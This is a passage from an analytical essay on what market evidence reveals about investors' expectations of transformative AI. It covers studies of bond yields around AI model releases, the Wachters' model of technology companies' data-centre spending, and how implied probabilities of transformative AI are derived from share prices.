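| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 releases after which they expected it later | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only one of the four results is significant at the usual 5% level. The correction also doesn't account for the choice between the two windows. Andrews and Farboodi note that a reader who wants a single p-value for each test can double the smaller of its two, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence is suggestive, but a cautious reader could still attribute it to chance.

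### Good and bad news about AI

The evidence is stronger for releases that made AGI seem closer. To identify them, the researchers used Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. More than 1,900 people had forecast when a single AI system would pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. If the median date moved earlier around a release, the researchers counted that release as good news about the speed of AI progress.

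Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases and showed no clear change around the other 13. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when a release brought the expected date forward by more. The rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. In the longer window it was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

This pattern makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI itself, but it is puzzling that yields didn't rise after the disappointing releases, as they should if slower progress has the opposite effect to faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these 13 releases may not have been bad news overall. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points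 around the disappointing ones, so the second group may have been mildly good news. However, this probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so it is little help in judging the 26 releases from November 2023 onwards.

### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the study came to a gloomier conclusion. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, used releases from 2023 and 2024 only, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wrote that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. Andrews had expected to find growth forecasts rising, if anything, and called the fall in yields "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. (That article also says that bond prices fell, when they rose.)

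Many readers took the study to mean that investors did not believe in transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi asked in the title of the September 2025 version whether markets believe in it, and the blog Marginal Revolution answered with one word, "No". The financial news site Risk.net headlined its report *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*.

But Andrews and Farboodi also wrote in that version that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moved the prices of bonds unrelated to AI companies. If investors thought AI irrelevant to the wider economy, yields should not have reacted. Andrews and Farboodi reached their "No" by also interpreting lower yields as lower growth forecasts. The July 2026 version keeps the claim that investors take transformative AI seriously, but treats lower growth forecasts as one of several possible explanations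 for the lower yields.

### Reading the falls as a growth forecast

The pessimistic reading comes from the formula r = ρ + γg + x, in which the interest rate r depends on impatience (ρ), expected growth (g, weighted by γ) and the yearly chance of extinction (x). Andrews and Farboodi let x also include the chance that the economy becomes so rich that money stops mattering. If impatience hasn't changed, a lower rate means investors expect less growth or think these extreme outcomes are less likely.

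They measured the change in the rates at which investors could agree today to lend money starting in ten years, because the model allows time for AI to affect growth. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. If growth explains the whole fall and γ is 2, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If extreme outcomes explain the whole fall, each release lowered the yearly probability of those outcomes by 0.098 percentage points.

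Over 30 releases, these small changes add up to a 1.47-point drop in yearly growth or a 2.93-point drop in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both totals are hard to believe. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only about 2.5% a year and thought that rapid AI progress would raise it. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which compounds to about 59% or more over thirty years. Few investors in 2022 can have thought extinction or limitless wealth was that likely.

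Bond prices also provide evidence that extreme outcomes don't fully explain the moves in yields. Long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS around the releases, whereas a change in the risk of extinction should move the prices of both in the same proportion. The difference suggests that investors also lowered their inflation forecasts.

Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields. In this model, uncertainty about AI's effect builds up over time, so it should lower rates for the distant future most. Andrews and Farboodi did not find this pattern. But the model treats the whole population as one person with an average income, so it does not capture people's fear of losing their own jobs.

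### Other reasons for yields to fall

Good news about AI could lower bond yields even if investors expect it to raise growth, for example if shareholders gain while the people who buy bonds lose. Suppose a shareholder consumes $60 a year and a worker, who owns only bonds, consumes $40. Both then come to expect that AI will raise the shareholder's consumption to $90 and lower the worker's to $30. Expected total consumption rises by 20%, but the worker expects to be poorer, so wants to save more and will accept a lower yield. Maresca's 2026 model works roughly like this. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, long-term yields should be used with caution when judging whether investors expect transformative AI.

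If this explanation is right, some shares should rise on the same news. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. But Borri and colleagues found that shares in the companies most exposed to AI outperformed those in the least exposed by about 1.1% over the three days around 29 releases from leading developers, after adjusting for the market. The gap was only 0.3% around 36 releases from other developers. So shareholders in some companies probably gained from AI news, but there is no sign that shareholders in general did.

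The bond evidence fits Maresca's earlier model much less well. In that model, a race for wealth raises interest rates before AI arrives, and rates then settle at about 35% when growth reaches 30% a year. News that AGI is closer should therefore push yields up.

A more optimistic possibility is that AI makes rich people richer and they save most of the gain, some of it in safe bonds. Yields could then fall even if nobody expected to become poorer. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models a boom in which interest rates rise while companies are investing, but end up lower, with higher wages. That early rise is hard to find in the data, since TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the good-news releases.

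PIMCO expects people to save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI. Farboodi gave MIT Sloan a similar explanation, in which AI displaces workers and increases inequality, but she said the study had no specific evidence for it.

### Better public finances

Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). They argue that faster growth would make US government debt safer, because taxes rise with the economy and most spending doesn't. They rely on Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue, while the spending required by existing law would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue by much more than it raised this spending.

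The effect on the value of the debt could be large. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. That is 4% of its market value of about $32 trillion. If the average payment on the debt is about six years away, a 4% gain means that yields fall by about 0.7 points, close to the 70 basis points they report. (Elsewhere in the same post they give 101 basis points.)

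In the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over the fifteen days around the releases. If, on this account, an extra 0.1 points of expected growth lowers the yield by 70 basis points, each release needed to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points to produce that fall. The same kind of fall can therefore imply slightly higher growth in one model and noticeably lower growth in another.

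The calculation depends heavily on what the government does in the distant future. The Budget Office forecasts that the government will spend more than it collects over the next thirty years, even before paying interest, so the value of its debt depends entirely on surpluses after 2055. Congress could also give the extra revenue away. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

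Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors thought US debt had become safer and found few. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, except briefly early in the window. If government debt had become safer than company debt, the gap between their yields should have widened on good AI news. Instead, the gap narrowed slightly on good news and widened around the disappointing releases.

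These tests don't rule the explanation out, because default insurance doesn't cover inflation. Inflation is one way a government can reduce the real value of its debt, and Kung and colleagues expect much of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation. But the inflation data don't fit their account well either. Expected inflation fell only at longer maturities around the good-news releases, but at every maturity around the disappointing ones.

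Kung and colleagues expect another large part of the fall to come from the term premium, the extra yield investors want for making one long loan instead of a series of short ones. PIMCO estimates that a lower term premium explains about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. That fits the public-finance explanation, but it would also fit greater demand for safe assets from any cause.

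Borrowing to build data centres pushes bond yields up. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect it to add to the supply of long-term bonds that investors must absorb. According to Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), this borrowing was part of the reason US government bond yields were higher by June 2026 than at the start of the year. AI could therefore raise yields over a year even if they fell around each new model's release.

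### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models Andrews and Farboodi studied are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own computers and charges for access. Björkegren added open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones.

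Yield changes around open and closed releases differed by 27 to 30 basis points. The statistical evidence for this difference is much stronger than for the rise around open releases, which had p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. For 30-year inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), the difference was only 15 to 18 basis points, so part of the effect on ordinary bonds came from inflation forecasts, which rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the average change in yields was roughly zero.

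Open and closed models use much the same technology, so the idea that AI progress in general lowers yields does not easily explain these results. Investors may care about who benefits. Björkegren cites research that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed ones of similar ability. If open models spread the gains more widely, bond buyers might expect to become richer, which would raise yields. Open models may also lead a wider range of companies to borrow and invest. Björkegren acknowledges that both ideas are guesses.

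Investors can also react to news in an open release that has little to do with the licence. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors reacted partly to claims that it had been unusually cheap to train, according to market commentaries cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A closed model that was cheap to train might have had the same effect.

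Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date of AGI closer and those that pushed it back, which was the distinction that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. Mixing open and closed models may explain part of the disagreement, if the two have opposite effects. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant. Their finding therefore depends partly on which companies count as leading developers.

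### How far to trust the evidence

The 30 releases provide less information than 30 separate experiments would, because their windows overlap. Each window covers 61 trading days, with 30 on either side of the release, so an average day in the study falls in more than two windows. An average day in 2025, which had 16 of the release dates, falls in about four. If yields had fallen in spring 2025 for an unrelated reason, the fall would have counted towards several releases at once.

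Unrelated events certainly affected some windows. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The 2025 versions of the study excluded 2025 from their main analysis, partly because of that year's tariff announcements, but more than half of the dates in the 2026 version are from 2025. To check whether a few such events explained the result, Andrews and Farboodi dropped every possible combination of one, two or three releases. Yields around the good-news releases still fell, though dropping some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. The direction was also the same in each of three periods (2022–23, 2024 and 2025) and after the researchers adjusted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

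The timing is harder to explain, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Early access could account for some of this, but Björkegren notes that a betting market on the release date of GPT-5 began to move only four days in advance. Details of what the model could do had been leaking for months, so investors may have learned about its quality before they learned its release date. AI companies may also tend to release models when markets are already moving in a certain direction, in which case the releases did not cause the falls.

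PIMCO looked only at the days of 43 major releases since January 2023, which excludes the weeks before each release. On those days, the real interest rate that investors expected five to ten years ahead fell by about 100 basis points in total, although it rose by about 100 over the whole period since January 2023. If that rate typically moves by 5 basis points a day, chance alone would usually move it by a total of about 33 basis points, up or down, over 43 days. A fall three times that size is unlikely to be luck, though PIMCO's short article doesn't report a formal test.

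A different check in the September 2025 version is less encouraging. If new models bring important news, yields should move more than usual around their release, in either direction. Andrews and Farboodi expected to find this, but yields moved by ordinary amounts, and more often downwards. An even mix of good and bad surprises would not produce that pattern, so either AI kept surprising investors in the same direction for two years or something else was lowering yields.

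Bond investors probably react to news about AI, since yields fall on several kinds of bond and the falls cluster around the releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner. But a fall in yields doesn't show whether investors expect more growth or less. Comparing yields across countries might help to tell the explanations apart. If AI mainly improves US public finances, US yields should fall by more than German or Japanese ones when a new model comes out. Yields should fall in all three countries if people everywhere fear for their jobs and save more.

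## What spending on data centres implies about expected growth

Spending on data centres may be better evidence of what managers expect from AI than bond trades are of what investors expect, because a company cannot recover that money as easily as an investor can sell a bond. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use spending by five large technology companies to calculate how much more productive AI would have to become to make that spending worthwhile.

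Jessica Wachter is a professor of finance at the Wharton School. Her brother Jonathan works at the hedge fund Point72, whose profits may depend on how investors see AI. The Wachters write that their views are not necessarily the fund's. They have published a spreadsheet of the model in which anyone can change the assumptions.

### What the companies spend

The Wachters add up capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

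| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Spending has since run slightly ahead of these figures. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that, by the end of October 2026, the four companies other than Oracle expected to spend $720–740 billion that year. The Wachters had forecast $690 billion. Adding their $65 billion forecast for Oracle brings the total to about $795 billion. Oracle itself forecast $90–95 billion for its financial year ending in May 2027, according to Holloway's *Oracle Q1 Results* (2026).

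The Wachters estimated 2027 spending from contracts, leases and sales forecasts because no company had yet given a figure for that year. Goldman Sachs later predicted that the five largest companies would spend $1.2 trillion, and Wall Street analysts predicted $1.1 trillion on average, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).

### From spending to a productivity jump

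The Wachters first estimate how much equipment the companies owned before the boom. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and that in 2022 the companies bought just enough to replace that loss. On these assumptions, the $155 billion the companies spent that year was a quarter of the value of their equipment, so they owned $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion.

The Wachters then suppose that AI suddenly became more productive before 2024. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns only 40 cents a year, of which 25 cents pays for replacement and 15 cents goes to investors. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the company reaches that point when it owns m times as much equipment.

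In the first year, the companies replace a quarter of their old equipment and buy enough to reach the new level. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger amount. The total has to match the $2,452 billion of spending from 2024 to 2027:

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m) = 2,452

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

Using $795 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027 raises the answer only to 2.8.

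The figure of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, a point that Jessica Wachter thought some readers on social media had missed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026). In the model, the jump makes existing equipment 93% more productive, and the companies then add equipment until output per dollar of equipment is back where it started. So the 2.7 measures how much more equipment the companies are buying, not how much more each chip produces. It can be read as an estimate of productivity only if the companies had a good reason to buy that equipment.

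Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers. If equipment loses only 15% of its value each year, the jump is 2.2 times. Some evidence from Oracle supports a longer life. According to Wallstreetcn, the company told analysts in September that expiring contracts for its AI chips had been renewed or resold at prices 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. But the higher prices may reflect the shortage of chips in 2026 more than how long chips last.

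Other corrections make the jump larger. The $155 billion includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. If $75 billion of that a year had nothing to do with AI, the companies started with only $320 billion of AI equipment, and the jump is 4.3 times. Most of the spending also comes in 2026 and 2027, not in 2024 as the formula assumes, so less of the new equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027. The companies will then own about 3.5 times as much as they started with.

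### Three scenarios for 2030

In the model, AI produces about 3.1% of US output before the jump. If the AI sector grows to 2.7 times its size and the rest of the economy stays the same, GDP rises by about 5%. A second jump of the same proportion would bring the sector to 7.2 times its original size, and a third to 19.5 times.

| Scenario | Further jumps in 2029–30 | Assumed chance | Extra GDP | AI's share of output | Yearly spending afterwards |
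|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The spending data support only the first row. Spread over seven years, 5% is about 0.8% a year, which Jessica Wachter compares to the information-technology boom of the 1990s. Even the Wachters' "transformative" scenario adds less than three percentage points a year, well short of what most people mean by transformative AI. More than $2 trillion of spending on data centres is therefore compatible with AI being an important but fairly ordinary technology.

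These figures could be too high, because the companies build and sell all over the world and some of the extra output would appear in other countries' GDP. But the model leaves out any gains to businesses that use AI, and Jessica Wachter accepts that this makes its growth estimates too low.

The moderate scenario would hurt companies that supply data centres. Every dollar of spending earns its required return and GDP rises by 5%, but their customers then have enough equipment and only need to replace it, so the customers' yearly spending falls by about 60% from its 2027 level. Nvidia's shareholders could lose a lot of money even though nobody had overestimated AI's effect on the economy up to that point.

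### Where the probabilities come from

The chances in the table are based on assuming that AI has a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years. The Wachters date the two 50% chances to 2028 and 2029, with the jumps arriving a year later. They chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at those odds, and Jessica Wachter called a coin flip "the best way to model nobody knows."

But not knowing whether something will happen doesn't make it 50% likely. The result also depends on how often the analyst flips the coin. With one flip a year for two years, the average extra GDP across the scenarios is 26%. With a single flip for the whole period, which seems an equally good way to represent "nobody knows", the average is 13%. With a 10% chance each year, it is 8.5%. The size of the later jumps is also an assumption, since the spending data give no evidence that a second jump would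 be as large as the first.

Spending in 2028 should provide a better test. In the model, companies that see a 50% chance of another jump start building before they know whether it will come, and want to spend $1.7 trillion that year. Companies that expect no further jump would spend only about $420 billion. Shortages of power and chips will keep actual spending from changing that abruptly, but a sharp fall would be strong evidence that managers don't expect another jump soon.

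For the years after 2030, the Wachters infer the chance of a jump from share prices. In May 2026, the yearly dividends of S&P 500 companies were 1.06% of their share prices. With steady growth, this dividend yield equals the discount rate minus the growth rate. The Wachters put the discount rate at about 8% after inflation, by adding an assumed equity risk premium of 5% to the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS and rounding up. Investors must then expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A jump makes the AI sector 169% larger, so if jumps supply all of that growth, their yearly chance p must satisfy

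p × 1.69 = 0.07

which gives p ≈ 4%.

Jumps in AI are unlikely to supply all the growth, because dividends were growing long before AI. If dividends would have grown by 2.5% a year without AI, the chance of a jump falls to 2.7%. It also falls to 2.7% if the equity risk premium is 3% instead of 5%. More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that share prices are right. If there is a bubble, part of the 4% reflects the bubble, so this figure cannot help settle whether shares are overpriced.

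If the chance of a jump is 4% a year, there is a 44% chance of no jump in twenty years. Starting from the moderate scenario, AI adds 30% to GDP by 2050 on average, or about 1% a year. The Wachters' headline forecast of 7% yearly long-run growth applies to the whole economy only once AI makes up nearly all of it.

The inputs therefore differ a great deal in quality:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Spending in 2022–2025 | Company accounts |
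| Spending in 2026 | Company forecasts, except for Microsoft, where the Wachters used analysts' estimates |
| Spending in 2027, which is 44% of the total | The Wachters' estimate |
| Equipment loses 25% of its value a year | Assumption based on accounting practice |
| 50% yearly chance of a jump in 2028 and 2029 | Assumption |
| Later jumps as large as the first | Assumption |
| 4% yearly chance after 2030 | Inferred from share prices and an assumed risk premium |

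### Why the safe interest rate hardly rises

The Wachters also calculate what a 4% yearly chance of a jump would do to interest rates and to the equity risk premium. With risk aversion of 3, the results are:

| | Safe real interest rate | Equity risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AI stays at 8% of the economy | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| AI stays at 39% of the economy | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| AI is nearly the whole economy | 4.2% | 3.5% |

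The safe rate rises by at most about half a percentage point. The premium rises by about three points, but only in the last row. If AI stays at 8% of the economy, it hardly moves. (The changes are more useful than the levels. The model's premium without AI is only 0.4%, while the Wachters assume 5% when they infer the chance of a jump.)

In the last row, a jump immediately raises everyone's consumption by 93%. A 4% chance of this adds about 3.7 points to expected yearly growth, and the average return on wealth rises by the same amount. Nearly all of the increase in return goes to people who take risk. Shares pay best after a jump, when another dollar is worth only about a seventh as much to their owners. People therefore demand a high return on shares and accept a low one on safe bonds. Chen instead predicts that people accept a low return on AI shares, because in his model a leap in AI makes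 ordinary investors poorer.

The small rise in the safe rate also depends on the Wachters setting people's dislike of risk at 3 but their dislike of uneven consumption over time at 1. If both were 3, as the simpler formula r = ρ + γg would require, the same chance of a jump would raise the safe rate by about 3.5 percentage points instead of half a point.

Even so, the model weakens the claim that low interest rates rule out transformative AI. If the Wachters are right about people's attitudes, investors could believe that the economy has a 4% chance of nearly doubling each year, and this would raise real rates by only half a point. Rates moved four times as far in 2022, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The Wachters add that faster growth would make US government debt safer, which could lower observed yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

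The model implies a larger rise in interest rates if investors expect a jump very soon. With the 50% chance for 2028 and 2029, the same formula gives a safe rate about 2.5 points higher in each of those years, even with AI at only 8% of the economy. Two such years would add less than 0.2 points a year to the yield of a 30-year bond, so this expectation could easily go unnoticed in long-term rates. It would be easier to detect in the rates at which investors agree today to lend for 2028 and 2029.

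### Whether the spending is worth its cost

All these estimates assume that the companies are spending sensibly. Jessica Wachter acknowledged this assumption on the conference call and said the paper's story would have a problem if companies were investing without thinking about the future. The Wachters write that the spending will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the productivity never arrives.

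Rivalry can lead companies to overbuild even if each one acts sensibly. Suppose customers will buy a fixed amount of computing, and each company expects to lose all its customers to a rival unless it can serve half the market. Five companies may then each build enough for half the market, and together they will own two and a half times the capacity customers need. An economist who inferred productivity from their spending would find a large jump, although none of the companies expected one.

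The Wachters try to answer this by repeating the calculation for each company, assuming it expects to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Every company is therefore spending as if it expected to grow a great deal, but they may not all be able to grow that much, and they may not expect the whole market to.

Cheap finance could have a similar effect. If the return investors require fell from 15% to 10%, the companies in the model would want 22% more equipment even if productivity didn't change, and the implied jump would shrink from 2.7 times to 2.2 times. Interest rates have risen since 2022, so this is probably not the main explanation. But for most of the boom, the companies paid for much of their building out of their own profits, which managers can spend without first persuading a lender.

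The four largest spenders had free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald reports that it was negative in the latest quarter for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Giving up this much cash makes the companies' optimism more believable than a forecast alone would. However, the money belongs to shareholders, and managers may be more afraid of missing the AI boom than of wasting money alongside every competitor. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" when explaining why the company could not spread its spending over 25 years.

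Long contracts also mean that spending responds slowly to changes in managers' beliefs. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, up from $332 billion six months earlier. If its managers lost confidence in AI tomorrow, the company would still spend much of that money.

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. US telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, well below the 2.4% that the Wachters' forecast implies for AI in 2026. Their method would probably have implied a large productivity jump then too. Jessica Wachter accepts that AI companies may be overinvesting in the same way, but points out that people eventually used the cables. By then, some of the companies that laid them had failed, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, which both went bankrupt in 2002. Unused AI chips would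 be a worse investment than unused cable. At the Wachters' rate of depreciation, a chip keeps less than a quarter of its value after five years, so it would be worth little if customers took a decade to arrive.

The Wachters prefer the comparison with railways. The US network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Companies abandoned 63% of the track, but mainly because cars and motorways replaced it decades later. The comparison shows that a technology can be useful even if much of its equipment is eventually abandoned. It is less reassuring for shareholders, because railway shares did badly in the 1850s.

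Some evidence also suggests that AI data centres can pay for themselves. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that new data centres would earn back their cost quickly if they stayed as busy as existing ones and prices held up. They warn that future demand is uncertain and that the equipment soon needs replacing. Companies may be spending less than they would like. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, which suggests that the cut reflected a shortage of supply rather than a loss of confidence.

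In their slides, the Wachters call the estimated jump a lower bound in one place and an upper bound in another. The estimate is too low if companies expect to earn more than the minimum return on their spending, and too high if they are overoptimistic. The spending data alone cannot show which is true.

### A much smaller estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. He started from the tasks people do at work rather than company spending. In this approach, the gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI takes over, multiplied by the saving on that work. For example, if AI cuts costs by 14% on 5% of all work, productivity rises by 0.7%.

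The Wachters' moderate scenario is about seven times as large as Acemoglu's estimate and arrives sooner. They disagree partly about how much work AI can do. Acemoglu's estimate is more likely to be wrong on this point, because AI has learned to do many more tasks since 2024. But the Wachters assume that customers will pay for the work, which his method is meant to check.

The two estimates also measure different things. Suppose AI does a job for $90 that used to cost $100 in wages. The AI company collects $90, which may be enough to justify its data centre, but the saving is only $10. Acemoglu's method counts the $10, while the Wachters count all $90 as extra output, which is reasonable only if the people who used to do the job find equally productive work elsewhere. AI companies could therefore earn a good return on their data centres even if Acemoglu is right that productivity will hardly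 rise.

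## How the two views can be combined

An analyst who takes both views seriously can ask what probability of transformative AI would make today's price fair. Let V₀ be a company's present value without transformative AI, V₁ its present value with it, and p the probability that it arrives. The fair price is

P = (1 − p)V₀ + pV₁

Solving for p gives the implied probability:

p = (P − V₀)/(V₁ − V₀)

If a company would be worth $1 trillion without transformative AI and $10 trillion with it, and its shares sell for $1.9 trillion in total, the implied probability of transformative AI is 0.9/9, or 10%.

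The two views inform different parts of the formula. Past booms are mainly evidence about V₀, because they show what usually happens when an exciting technology turns out to be ordinary. Reasoning about what AI could do is evidence about p and V₁.

### Probably overpriced, but cheap on average

Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance values this company at $3.7 trillion and expects an average gain of 95%. But they also see a 70% chance that it is worth only $1 trillion, in which case a buyer loses 47%.

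| Believed chance of transformative AI | Value of the company | Average gain at a price of $1.9 trillion | Chance of losing 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.18 trillion | −38% | 98% |
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | 0% | 90% |
| 30% | $3.7 trillion | +95% | 70% |
| 50% | $5.5 trillion | +189% | 50% |

In the first three rows, the shares will probably turn out to have cost too much. A sceptic who says so and an enthusiast who calls them cheap can both be right, because the sceptic is describing the most likely outcome and the enthusiast the average of all possible outcomes. Whether people disagree depends on how likely they think the good outcome is and how good they think it would be, and asking them whether AI shares are in a bubble will not reveal either.

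Buying several AI companies would not spread this risk much, since they would all do badly if transformative AI never came. For an investor with a risk aversion of 1 who put all their money into these shares, the bet, despite its average gain of 95%, would be worth only about as much as a certain 5% gain.

### How fragile the implied probability is

Nobody can observe V₀ or V₁, and modest changes to either give very different answers. The table keeps the price at $1.9 trillion.

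| | V₁ = $3 trillion | V₁ = $5 trillion | V₁ = $10 trillion | V₁ = $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ = $0.5 trillion | 56% | 31% | 15% | 7% |
| V₀ = $1 trillion | 45% | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| V₀ = $1.5 trillion | 27% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

V₁ could be as low as $3 trillion even if AI transforms the economy, because competitors, governments or private companies might take most of the profits. If V₀ is above $1.9 trillion, the formula gives a negative probability, which means the shares would be cheap even if transformative AI were impossible.

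The implied probability also depends on the discount rate. At a rate of 8%, a company that will be worth $21.6 trillion in ten years is worth $10 trillion today. If transformative AI raised the rate to 15%, V₁ would fall to $5.3 trillion and the implied probability would rise from 10% to 21%. If the payoff were twenty years away instead, with V₁ still $10 trillion at 8%, the same increase in the rate would raise the implied probability to 49%.

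A probability calculated this way may mean little, as Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company show. Suppose V₁ is $10 trillion and V₀ is PitchBook's estimate of $1.42 trillion. The listing price then implies a 1% chance of transformative AI, and the price on 4 December implies 10%. If V₀ is instead Morningstar's estimate of $1.7 trillion, the December figure is 7% and the listing price was too low to imply any chance. Investors more likely changed their minds about Anthropic's ordinary business, which the calculation holds fixed, than became ten times as confident in transformative AI in just over two weeks. Both analysts may also have included some chance of transformative AI in their estimates, which would make V₀ too high and p too low.

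### Why it is not a plain forecast

Even with perfect estimates of V₀ and V₁, p would reflect how much investors value money in each outcome as well as how likely they think it is. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis calculates similar figures from option prices, and its *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* explains that they also combine the two. Investors pay more for a share that pays out when they are poor, which raises the implied probability of that outcome.

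Let π be the chance that investors really give transformative AI, and w the value to them of an extra dollar if it arrives, compared with an extra dollar if it doesn't. The implied probability is then

p = πw/(1 − π + πw)

In Chen's model, AI makes ordinary investors poorer and w is about 3.2, so an implied probability of 10% means investors think the chance is only about 3%. In the Wachters' model, AI can make everyone much richer and w falls to about a seventh, so the same 10% means investors think the chance is about 44%. Readers therefore have to decide who would gain from AI before they can use share prices to estimate how likely investors think it is.

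### Ways of weighing the two views

The distinction between the two views comes from psychology. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school course on decision-making. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on such projects, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought to use this knowledge in his own estimate. The team finished eight years later.

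Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner recommend in *Superforecasting* (2015) that forecasters start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. For the example company, suppose 2% of technologies this exciting become transformative, which is odds of 1 to 49. A forecaster multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if AI were going to be transformative than if it weren't. Reaching 10% requires a factor of about 5, and reaching 30% a factor of 21. Leaving aside the adjustment for risk, the person who believes 30% therefore treats the same evidence as about four times as strong as an investor who thinks the price is right does.

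A factor of 21 requires very strong evidence. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI will soon do most mental work, and a 30% chance if it will excel mainly at problems whose answers a computer can check. That is a factor of 3, so three independent pieces of evidence this strong would be enough. But progress in mathematics and progress in programming are not independent, because both come largely from the same improvements in the models.

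The base rate is also uncertain, because the Industrial Revolution is the only modern case of a change in growth on this scale. A forecaster could reasonably start from 0.5% or 10%. Still, this method lets two people see exactly where they disagree.

Averaging is simpler, but the answer depends on what one averages. The ordinary average of 2% and 30% is 16%, which makes the company worth $2.44 trillion, 28% more than its price. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them together and taking the square root, which gives a probability of 8.6% and a value of $1.77 trillion, 7% less than the price. Whether the shares are cheap or expensive therefore depends on the averaging method. Tetlock and his colleagues also found that pushing the average of many forecasts towards 0% or 100% could improve it, because each forecaster knows things that the others don't. This would be harder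 to justify here, since both camps rely mostly on the same public facts.

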